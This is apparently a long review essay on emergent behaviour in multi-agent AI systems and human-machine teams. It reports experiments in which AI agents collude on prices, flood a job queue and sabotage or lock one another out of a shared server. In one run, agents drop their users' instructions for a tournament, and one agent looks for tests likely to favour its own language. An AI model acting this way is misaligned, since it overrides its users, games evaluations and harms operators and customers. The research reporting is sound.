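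De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The largest groups they tested had 1,000 agents, but the evidence is weakest there because they timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of that size.

### From surprise to prediction

The law lets a tester predict whether 50 agents will agree before any of them interact, whereas previously the natural way to find out was to run them. The tester shows a single agent lists of 50 opinions with majorities of different sizes, records its choices and estimates β. For a group of 50, the threshold for rapid unanimity is a β of about 1.96. The group should become unanimous quickly if β is 3, settle at a lasting majority of about 93% if it is 1.5, and form no lasting majority if it is 0.8.

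The consensus is still emergent because it depends on the agents seeing one another's choices. The prediction works because the test measures how one agent responds to others. Asking a lone agent for its favourite letter would not show whether a group would agree.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the law to opinions on which models do lean one way, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They added a bias, *h*, to the formula:

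P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

If the majority force is strong and the bias weak, a group that starts on the side its members disfavour can stay there. The researchers calculated where the boundary between staying and returning should lie, then tested it on nine models, using 20 random pairs of opinions per model and ten groups per pair. Each group started with 95% of its agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed there from those for which groups returned.

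The original law leaves out much of what agents do at work. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks. The law's agents have no memory and earn no reward, and neither letter is the correct answer. The agents in Flint and colleagues' word game do have memories and rewards, and predicting their behaviour takes a table of 1,365 memory states, whereas the letter experiment needed one number. If one option were correct, an agent might check the facts and resist a mistaken majority. The bias term could represent a constant pull towards the right answer, but not an agent that changes its mind when it finds new evidence.

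In the letter experiment, every agent also sees all the others, whereas agents in a company may see only a few colleagues. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the network determines what information reaches each agent and so can determine how the group behaves. The same majority force could then lead to different outcomes in two teams that are connected differently.

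### When expected effects become unexpected again

A prediction based on measurements of one system may not hold after that system changes, most obviously when an operator replaces the model. Itkin repeated the majority-force measurements with the original prompt and six models, some of them newer. The force did not weaken as groups grew with Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, but it did with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. An operator who moves a large group from one of these older models to a newer one may therefore find that agents that used to disagree now all agree, even though the operator's own code hasn't changed.

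A small change to the prompt can have a similar effect. When Itkin added a tally of the two opinions, GPT-4o's majority force stopped weakening as the group grew. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion in long lists when asked to do so directly. It seems to have difficulty when it must pick out a narrow majority without being asked to look for one. A developer might add a tally to make the prompt clearer and unknowingly remove the limit on how large a group can agree.

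Itkin's size limits mark where a majority stops lasting, while those in the table mark where unanimity becomes impractical, so the two are not comparable. For example, DeepSeek's chat model has a majority force of about 1.9 at every size tested, so it has no limit by Itkin's criterion, but its limit would be about 45 agents by the unanimity criterion. In groups larger than that, around 3% of agents would typically dissent. A written prediction of "consensus" therefore has to specify how much agreement counts as consensus.

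Changes in membership can matter just as much. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied people and AI agents playing a collaborative description game together. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, they adapted to the people's way of describing things, and consensus was 8% stronger than in all-human groups. When agents made up a large share, people adapted to them instead. Consensus was about equally strong in both cases, so measuring only its strength would not have revealed who adapted to whom.

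Adding more agents of the same kind can also invalidate a prediction. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, the choice of word became certain once the group was large enough, but the required size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The same group of agents can behave differently depending on its history. In one experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, 50 agents shared an opinion about how to classify gender. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the opposite view, and the group switched sides. It did not switch back after the stubborn agents left, although no agent remembered them. When the topic was energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents. A tester who knows a group's model, prompt and size may therefore still predict the wrong outcome without knowing the group's starting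 state.

Nearby systems are also part of the environment, so Porter and colleagues want testers to retest the whole set together when a new system joins it. Richard and colleagues suggest that a measured change in how agents interact could reopen a system's accreditation, the formal approval for its use. They describe Rath's proposal to monitor agents during integration testing and after deployment for gradual drift in response consistency, tool use, coordination and compliance with behavioural limits. This monitoring could alert testers that a prediction is out of date even when nobody has deliberately changed the system.

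## Desirable and undesirable emergent behaviour

An emergent effect is desirable if a named party, such as the system's operator or the public, judges that it serves the system's purpose. *Digital Twin* (Grieves and Vickers, 2017) points out that rapid, unstable growth, as in an explosion, is useful in a weapon, although it sounds like something to avoid. *Exploiting the Phenomena of Emergence* (Beautement, 2001) quotes a similar view, that whether interference between software services is constructive or destructive "depends on the observer's context".

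Whether an emergent behaviour is desirable also depends on the level of analysis, because the same behaviour can help one agent but hurt its team, or help a team but hurt the public. It depends on conditions too, since behaviour that is harmless in a lightly loaded system can block a busy one.

Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments on the company's Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

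### Prices that suit the sellers

In one experiment, Anthropic put three to eight AI agents into a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

In the simplest version of this game, competition pushes the price down to roughly the wholesale cost. Suppose the wholesale cost is 10 and four sellers charge 15, sharing 100 sales equally. Each makes a profit of 125. A seller who cuts the price to 14.99 takes all 100 sales and makes 499, so the sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10.

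The calculation changes if the same sellers meet round after round. Undercutting then earns 499 once and very little afterwards, because the others respond. Staying at 15 earns 125 every round, which adds up to 500 after four rounds. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep prices high if each expects the others to do the same.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

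The high prices are desirable for the sellers and undesirable for the buyers, who pay for the sellers' extra profit. Low prices in a competitive market are also emergent, since a seller without rivals could charge as much as buyers would pay. The listings board can support either outcome, because sellers who see one another's prices can undercut or match them.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that AI sellers could drift into keeping prices high without any explicit channel for coordination. They simulated 15 kinds of risk, repeated each condition several times and judged the results with measures defined in advance. To isolate causes, they changed only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom, and kept the agents' roles, prompts and goals the same.

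One of their simulations shows that the same behaviour can be desirable for individual agents but undesirable for the system as a whole. Several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time, and each could pay a fee to guarantee its place in the queue. Sometimes two agents tacitly gave each other priority and repeatedly took the cheap slots. The others had to wait or pay more, and some of their jobs could remain unfinished. The two agents' owners would be pleased if they tested only how quickly their own jobs finished, but the operator of the shared computers would see a system that served some users well and disadvantaged others.

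### When every agent makes the same choice

Two AI agents with the same model, instructions and surrounding software often do the same thing, even when they have many options, whereas two people given the same task will often approach it differently. In an early version of a game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

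The matching choices are probably not emergent. Thirty agents that could not contact one another would presumably choose the same branch name just as often, because the similarity comes from the model they share. The emergent behaviour arises when the agents make these choices in a shared system, where one agent's branch can interfere with another's.

This can do a lot of damage. For example, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

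Most of those requests were presumably repeats, so the figures do not mean that the agents lost more than two million separate jobs. Anthropic also does not report how many jobs the system could have completed if the agents had taken turns, so readers cannot measure the loss, but the mechanism is clear. An agent alone on the system could ask 30 times a second without harm, and might get its job accepted slightly sooner. When all the agents do this, each one's requests make it harder for the others to get through, and an agent that asks less often is likely to fall behind.

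Similarity between agents can also be useful. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) cites earlier work in which populations of identical agents converged on shared naming conventions without instruction. Such conventions help agents recognise one another's files, but cause trouble if agents that need distinct names all choose the same one.

The prisoner's dilemma is a clearer example of how uniform behaviour can be desirable or undesirable. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. If the players' choices always match, neither can exploit the other, and both earn either 3 points or 1. In a repeated version with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.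 If they had all kept cooperating, acting alike would have given them the best result they could share.

Clear instructions can reduce this kind of clash, but Huang and colleagues found that teams performed worst when their tasks were moderately ambiguous. Agents followed instructions well when assignments were very clear, and adapted and divided the work themselves when assignments were very vague. When instructions were partial, their attempts to adapt conflicted with the roles they already had. An operator who adds detail to a vague brief could therefore make the team perform worse until the brief is clear enough.

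### Trust within a group

Groups should be able to make better decisions than their members when each member knows something useful. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everybody knows favour the wrong option and the facts known only to individual members favour the right one.

Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three good points about Anna, and each also knows one good point about Ben that the others don't know. Each agent therefore counts three points for Anna and one for Ben. If they share what they know, Ben leads by four to three.

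Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this type in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property. The agents talked and then voted, and a group succeeded if a majority chose the better option. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts chose the better option almost every time.

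Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%, because a 2–2 tie counts as a failure. Most models therefore did no better than chance, or only slightly better. Anthropic compares the results with research on people, who tend to discuss what everybody already knows. They either fail to mention private facts or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

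Talking may still have helped these groups. In the hiring example, four agents who voted without talking would all choose Anna, so their success rate would be zero. If Anthropic's scenarios work similarly, talking helped even the weaker groups, although far less than it could have. As with the search drones, comparing the group with a single agent is useful to an operator who could use a single agent instead. An operator who has to keep the facts separate, perhaps to protect confidential records, needs to compare the group with agents who vote without talking.

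Groups can also fail because their members trust one another too much. In a related experiment, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher rates of lying, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy on the route task fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

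Willingness to believe another agent therefore helps the group in the experiment where a colleague has the decisive fact, and harms it in the one where a colleague is lying. Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did best on the hidden facts and also resisted the liar better than the Sonnet models, so an agent that is better at judging what to believe can improve on both.

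Huang and colleagues found that groups could also override people or agents who had good reasons to disagree. In repeated discussions, the majority view tended to prevail even when the moderator initially opposed it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's position. The tendency to side with the majority, which De Marzo and colleagues measured, is convenient when agents only have to agree on a label, but here it suppressed the better-informed view.

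### Three agents and one server

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same model access to one server and asked each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. The researchers observed them over four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, protected their own and became increasingly aggressive. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

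Three people had in effect given contradictory instructions, so at least two of the rewrites were bound to fail however the agents behaved. The sabotage, by contrast, was emergent, because an agent working alone on the server would have had no other agents to fight. It could also leave the operator with a damaged server and locked accounts, as well as two abandoned rewrites.

The researchers recorded the outcome of each conflict. A conflict could end by force, through a lockout, or because all but one of the agents gave up. It could also end in a truce, if all the agents agreed to a resolution, or remain unsettled. About 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

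The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, a Mythos 5 agent first locked out the others and later reversed the lockout as part of a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly but are not necessarily better coordinated. An operator whose server has to stay available would also care about how much damage the agents did before they reached a truce.

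A peaceful ending can still be bad for somebody. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents cleaned up their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead agreed to a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the others eventually conceded.

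The server's operator might be pleased that the fighting had stopped. The two users whose agents conceded would have less reason to be pleased, because the agents had abandoned their users' instructions after a contest the users had not agreed to. The Rust user got the desired language, though perhaps not because it was the best choice for the program. A truce that refers the question to a person takes longer but leaves the decision with the people entitled to make it, and I expect most operators would prefer it.

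### Four combinations

Porter and colleagues credit their scheme of four combinations to *Defining and addressing the risk of undesirable emergent properties* (Ferreira, Faezipour and Corley, 2013). Ferreira and colleagues discuss a taxonomy of emergent properties and argue that organisations should manage undesirable ones as risks throughout a system's life. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues use the same four combinations in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, but call the effects "beneficial" and "detrimental". Grieves and Vickers distinguish predicted from unpredicted behaviour instead.

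| Combination | Example | Whose view | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and desirable | Linked clocks keep the right time although one is faulty | The system's operator | Confirm that the effect works |
| Expected and undesirable | Two booking processes block each other forever | The operator and customers | Design it out, or control it with procedures and test them |
| Unexpected and desirable | Simulated players find a new way over a wall | The researchers studying them | Find the cause, then test it before relying on it |
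| Unexpected and undesirable | Agents flood a job queue | The queue's operator | Explore before use and monitor during use |

The clock example comes from Kopetz and colleagues. Every computer in a network has a clock that may drift or fail. The computers regularly exchange their readings, calculate a common time from them and adjust their clocks to match. In theory, tolerating *k* faulty clocks requires at least 3*k* + 1 clocks, so four can tolerate one fault and seven can tolerate two. A single clock cannot correct itself this way, so the reliable time is emergent, and the designers expected it. The appropriate response is to check that the real network behaves as the theory predicts, including when a clock is faulty.

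The booking example is a deadlock. One kind of process takes exclusive control of the payment record and then the seat record, while another kind takes them in the opposite order. Each kind runs without trouble on its own. But if one process holds the payment record while another holds the seat record, each waits for the other and neither can finish. Kopetz and colleagues recall that early deadlocks surprised engineers, who could fully explain them by around 1970. Deadlock is still undesirable, but it is now expected, and computing students learn how to prevent it, for example by making every process take the records in the same order.

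Designers can't remove some expected problems, because doing so would be too expensive or because they don't control all the components. Porter and colleagues say the people running a system may deal with these problems through its concept of operations, which describes how they will use it. Testers should then assess whether such procedures reduce the harm, according to Porter and colleagues. For the three agents on one server, a company could require one person to approve every major change to that server. A tester could then submit conflicting requests through different departments and see whether anybody stopped them before the agents started work.

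Grieves and Vickers are stricter and call it engineering malpractice to know about an undesirable behaviour and do nothing. A procedure would satisfy them on that point only if it worked. Huang and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the easiest procedure, which is to tell the agents to behave. Even when warned against collusion or told to be fair, agents could settle into exploitative strategies when these benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented them. For the job queue, a limit on how often each agent may ask is therefore likely to work better than telling agents to be patient, because it removes the advantage of asking constantly.

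Anthropic presents failures like the flooded queue as unexpected, although it published no predictions from before the experiments. Anybody who has read about the flood can now expect something similar, so for them it is an expected failure, like the deadlock. For effects that nobody has yet seen, Kopetz and colleagues recommend an independent monitor that compares the system's state with the intended state and raises an alarm when they diverge. Such a monitor can be built without knowing how the agents work. For the queue, it could have compared the number of requests with the number of accepted jobs, and it would have raised an alarm long before the two-millionth request.

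Unexpected but desirable behaviour receives the least attention. Kopetz and colleagues call it a positive surprise and do not discuss it further. Grieves and Vickers say that it hurts only the pride of the designers, who did not understand their system well enough to predict the benefit.

### Whether to hunt for good surprises

Porter and colleagues write that unexpected desirable behaviour can be rare and difficult to achieve, that development strategies relying on it will probably run into trouble, and that searching for it is an inefficient use of test resources. However, they also note in the same report that people want AI partly because it may discover solutions nobody has considered.

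They acknowledge two exceptions, both from the AI company OpenAI. In 2019, its researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams. The hiders earned a reward when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Neither team earned a reward for using the boxes, walls and ramps in the simulation. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes. The seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then found that they could stand on a box and ride it to a shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulation allowed. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes too.

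These strategies came from interaction, because each team's improvement gave the other a new problem to solve. The researchers welcomed the box-riding because they wanted to see how far competition could push the agents. An engineer using the same simulation to train warehouse robots would probably have called it a flaw, since a real robot cannot move a box by standing on it and pushing. The other exception was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. It used some tactics human players did not expect, and in 2019 it beat the reigning world champions.

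Both games were simulated, so agents could fail millions of times without breaking anything. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, applied the approach to real drones. They trained two drones to race each other in simulation, then flew them in an indoor arena without further training. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for abrupt turns. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block, although they earned no points for doing so.

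The usual way to train a racing drone is to reward it continuously for getting closer to the next gate. This works well on an open track, but Pasumarti and colleagues placed obstacles so that a drone sometimes had to fly away from a gate before it could reach it, and the usual reward penalises that detour. This reward also gives a drone no reason to leave the fastest line to block an opponent. Drones trained by racing against opponents outperformed drones trained alone with the usual reward, especially when there were obstacles, and their skills carried over more reliably from simulation to real flight. They also coped to some degree with opponents they had not met in training.

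This counts against Porter and colleagues' warning about development strategies, at least for tasks with a good simulator and a clear measure of success. It is weaker evidence about unexpected behaviour, because Pasumarti and colleagues knew of the hide-and-seek work and set out to see whether competition would produce racing tactics. They did not specify when a drone should block or overtake, but they hoped it would learn to do so. They were searching within a range of solutions they had chosen, which is more promising than building a system and waiting for something useful to happen.

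The experiments of 2026 produced some behaviour that nobody prescribed and that may count as desirable. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, agents with identical instructions built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The tournament on the shared server is another example, although opinions of its value differ. Neither shows how common desirable surprises are, because researchers choose which episodes to describe and nobody has counted the rest. Porter and colleagues' claim that they are rare is therefore still a judgement.

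Testers do not necessarily need a separate search to count unexpected behaviours. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, labels what the agents do with a fixed list of tags, such as specialisation, territoriality and record keeping. Another tag is for unexpected behaviour that fits none of the others, which the labeller describes in words. This tag applies whether the behaviour is good or bad. Testers already reading records to find problems could use a similar label, then ask the operator and the users what they think of each case.

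Testers deciding whether a system is fit for use have reason to put harmful surprises first, even if good ones turn out to be common, because overlooking a danger may hurt somebody, which is worse than missing a benefit. Developers looking for a better way to fly a drone have less reason to do this, because they can discard a thousand bad strategies in simulation and keep one good one.

However, concentrating on harm can lead engineers to suppress good interactions along with bad ones. Beautement observes that they often find locking a system down the easiest way to suppress bad interactions, even though it has this effect. Preventing sellers from seeing one another's prices would make it harder for them to match prices, but also harder to compete. Making agents work in isolation would prevent conflicts over a server, but also stop them from sharing private facts that lead to a better decision.

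Unexpected desirable behaviour also becomes risky to ignore once people depend on it. Suppose a company finds that its agents have started checking one another's invoices without instruction, and it reduces the number of human checkers. If a model update stops the agents' checks, errors that people used to catch will go through, and the system will not raise an alert because the checks were never a requirement. Before cutting staff, the company should find out why the agents check invoices and make the checks a written requirement. It should then retest this behaviour after every update.

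## Gains and losses when people and machines work together

A human-machine team's performance is an emergent effect because it depends on what the members do with each other's work. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Vickers, Carter and colleagues (2021) warn military testers that they cannot predict a team's performance from what they know about its individual members.

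Suppose a doctor and an AI system both look for fractures in X-rays. Alone, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 85%. When the doctor sees the system's answer before making the final decision, the team is right 83% of the time. This is 3 percentage points better than the doctor alone and 2 points worse than the system alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) names these two standards. A team achieves human augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI system alone. The doctor and the system have achieved augmentation but not synergy.

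Augmentation is the right standard where the law or safety rules require a person to decide, because the hospital then only needs to know whether the system helps. If the hospital is free to let the system decide alone, it should require synergy, since otherwise it is paying for a doctor's time and getting worse answers than the system would give alone. Augmentation is also easy to achieve with an accurate machine because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, the person can accept all of the machine's advice. In this example, that would raise the doctor's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

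### How disagreements decide the score

If the doctor's errors and the system's errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%, of the X-rays. For 100 X-rays, the average result is:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 68 | 12 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 17 | 3 |

Assuming the doctor never changes an answer on which the doctor and the system agree, the team's score depends on the 29 X-rays on which they disagree. It could range from 68%, if the doctor always picks the wrong answer, to 97%, if the doctor always picks the right one. To reach 83%, the doctor has to be right on 15 of the 29. Tossing a coin would get 14.5 right on average, for a score of 82.5%, so the doctor's judgement adds only half a point to this no-interaction baseline. Siding with the system every time would get 17 right, so synergy requires at least 18.

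In practice, errors are often not independent, because a blurred image can mislead both members. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong as

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the doctor and the system are both wrong on about 10% of X-rays, and the ceiling drops from 97% to 90%. At about 0.84, the doctor makes every error that the system makes, and the ceiling is the system's own 85%.

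Guo and colleagues argue that synergy can become impossible before that point if the team has only the two answers and each member's confidence to go on. As errors become more correlated, both members are unsure in more of their disagreements, so comparing their confidence doesn't help. Their simple formula for the cut-off applies only to members who are close to guessing, so it doesn't apply to this doctor and system.

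A team can exceed the 97% ceiling because discussion sometimes produces an answer that neither member started with, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical studies, including one on spinal X-rays. In 14 cases from that study, the orthopaedist's initial answer and the AI system's answer were both wrong, but the orthopaedist's final decision was right in 10. Perhaps the advice prompted a second look. Second looks can also introduce errors, as the orthopaedists abandoned 16 correct answers on which they and the system had agreed.

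Working well with a machine seems to be a skill of its own. Riedl and Rosas describe a study by Riedl and Weidmann that estimated how well people answered questions alone and with an AI system, and found that these were statistically distinct abilities. People did better with the AI system even on questions that it could not answer alone, so they were not just copying it. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people did with the system but not how well they did alone. For someone with a theory of mind score of zero, the estimated benefit of the system was about zero, although the margin of error was wide.

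### What experiments found up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size is a comparison between a human-AI combination and its members working alone. Because the experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, they converted the results to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

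| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI system was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, teams therefore achieved augmentation but not synergy. The losses appeared in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the measured average was positive, but with only 34 effect sizes, the true average could easily be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

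One of the pooled studies used the same procedure for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the X-ray example, in which the result depends on the cases where the person and the machine disagree.

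In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to count as evidence of synergy.

### What newer models changed

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of those experiments used simple classifiers, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The paper also cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4, an early example of a capable general model. Doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

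In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. This produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced this loss to 0.20, so there is no clear sign that it has changed since the earlier analysis.

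Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI system alone, so more than 90% of them cannot be used to assess synergy. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments presumably used models well behind those of late 2026. A better model may help a team, but it also raises the standard for synergy, because the team has to outperform the model alone.

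Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task. Gains over the person alone were larger when the AI system gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, because the studies also differed in many other ways.

Combining people and machines can improve results in a particular job even if it worsens them on average. In an experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order, each with a recommendation from a conventional ordering algorithm. When people also saw the language model's proposal, they scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately. The experiment covered only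 three patterns of demand.

### A synthetic pilot

A machine can also change how the people in a team deal with each other. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments in which teams of three, communicating only by text message, flew a simulated aircraft and photographed targets. A navigator supplied the route, a pilot controlled speed and altitude, and a photographer set the camera and told the others whether each picture was good. A good photograph required the right altitude and camera settings at the right moment, so information had to arrive in time.

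The first experiment had 20 teams, all with a human participant as pilot. In half of them, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was a synthetic agent. Believing this led them to like the pilot more and find the work less demanding, but it also led their teams to plan less and photograph targets less efficiently.

The second experiment used an actual synthetic pilot, which was built on a computer model of human thinking called ACT-R and could understand only plain, unambiguous messages. Ten teams flew with this pilot, ten with an ordinary participant, and ten with a trained experimenter who followed a script and asked for information at the right times. The experimenter's teams had the best overall scores and dealt best with unexpected problems. The other two groups did equally well on both measures, but teams with the synthetic pilot were the least efficient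 at individual targets.

To measure coordination, the researchers recorded whether each member had sent a message in each minute of a 40-minute mission. They then looked for moments at which the team's pattern of messages recurred, and calculated a score called determinism:

determinism = recurrences that form part of a repeated sequence ÷ all recurrences

If the pattern of messages in minute 5 appears again in minute 20, that is one recurrence. If minutes 6 and 7 also match minutes 21 and 22, the team has repeated a sequence, and all three recurrences count towards determinism. Determinism ranges from 0% for a team that never repeats a sequence to 100% for a team that repeats one routine perfectly.

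Demir and colleagues give one example team from each group. The team with the synthetic pilot scored 52%, the experimenter's team 47% and the team with an ordinary participant 34%. The researchers describe coordination as rigid in the synthetic-pilot group, metastable (neither rigid nor unstable) in the experimenter group and unstable in the ordinary-participant group.

The rigid teams did badly because their members rarely volunteered information. The synthetic pilot asked for what it needed but did not anticipate what the others needed, and its teammates also came to ask for information more than they offered it. Some of the regularity came from all three staying silent. A fixed routine can work while a mission goes to plan, but when something unexpected happens, people may not know what to ask for. Unstable teams also did badly, presumably because their communication was too irregular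 for members to count on getting a message when they needed it. Teams in between had a dependable routine but could depart from it.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the experimenter was better trained than the other pilots and prompted teammates for information. These differences could have produced both the moderate coordination and the better results. The experiment does show that one member can change how the others communicate, since the navigators and photographers were ordinary participants in every group.

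In the third experiment, 20 teams flew ten missions with an experimenter who imitated the limited synthetic pilot. The researchers introduced faults in the displays and made the pilot misunderstand messages or fail to anticipate what was needed. In the last mission, they added a cyber-attack in which the pilot flew to a dangerous site while claiming otherwise. Over the missions, teams got better at overcoming display faults but worse at overcoming the pilot's failures, and they coped poorly with the attack. One team that overcame all three kinds of problem in the final mission had a determinism of 48%, while a team that overcame only the display fault had 54%. The two teams differed more clearly in communication than in these scores, as the successful team's members wrote to one another more often during every failure.

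### Relying on the machine too much or too little

A human-machine team can get a case wrong even when one of its members had the right answer. This happens through over-reliance, when a person who would have been right alone accepts the machine's wrong answer, or through under-reliance, when a person rejects the machine's right answer and keeps their own wrong one.

Researchers can count both errors by asking the person to answer first, then showing the machine's answer and recording the final decision. All seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed used this method. In a study of bowel lesions, endoscopists were initially right when the AI system was wrong in 1,494 cases, and they switched to the wrong diagnosis in 36% of them. In a study of knee scans, radiologists were initially wrong when the system was right in 284 cases, and they kept their wrong diagnosis in 84% of them.

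Four of the seven studies found no synergy, and in all four the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit under-reliance better. In those four studies, rejecting correct advice led to roughly 6 to 11 times as many clinician errors as accepting wrong advice. The clinicians answered before seeing the machine's advice, which may have committed them to their own view. Over-reliance might have been more common if the machine had answered first, but it would have been harder to count without knowing what the clinicians would have said alone.

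The same fault in an AI system can lead people to rely on it too much or too little. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an AI system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. A busy controller who can't understand the recommendation in time may accept it anyway, while one who has seen this happen before may ignore the system altogether. A tester who looked only at the quality of the recommendations would not predict either reaction.

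Porter and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is what people do, from trust, which is what they believe. People often say "it depends" when asked whether they trust a system, so testers should ask about particular tasks and conditions. Testers should also let people choose whether to use the system in some trials. Military units have left equipment behind or switched it off despite orders to use it, and testers cannot discover this if they force people to use the system.

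### Too much work, or too little

Several machines can overload a person even when each needs little attention. Suppose a supervisor who could easily watch one drone has to oversee ten, and checking each takes 30 seconds. The supervisor gets back to any one drone only every five minutes and will usually miss a fault that must be caught within one minute. The drones keep flying, so the team appears to be working normally although nobody is effectively supervising it.

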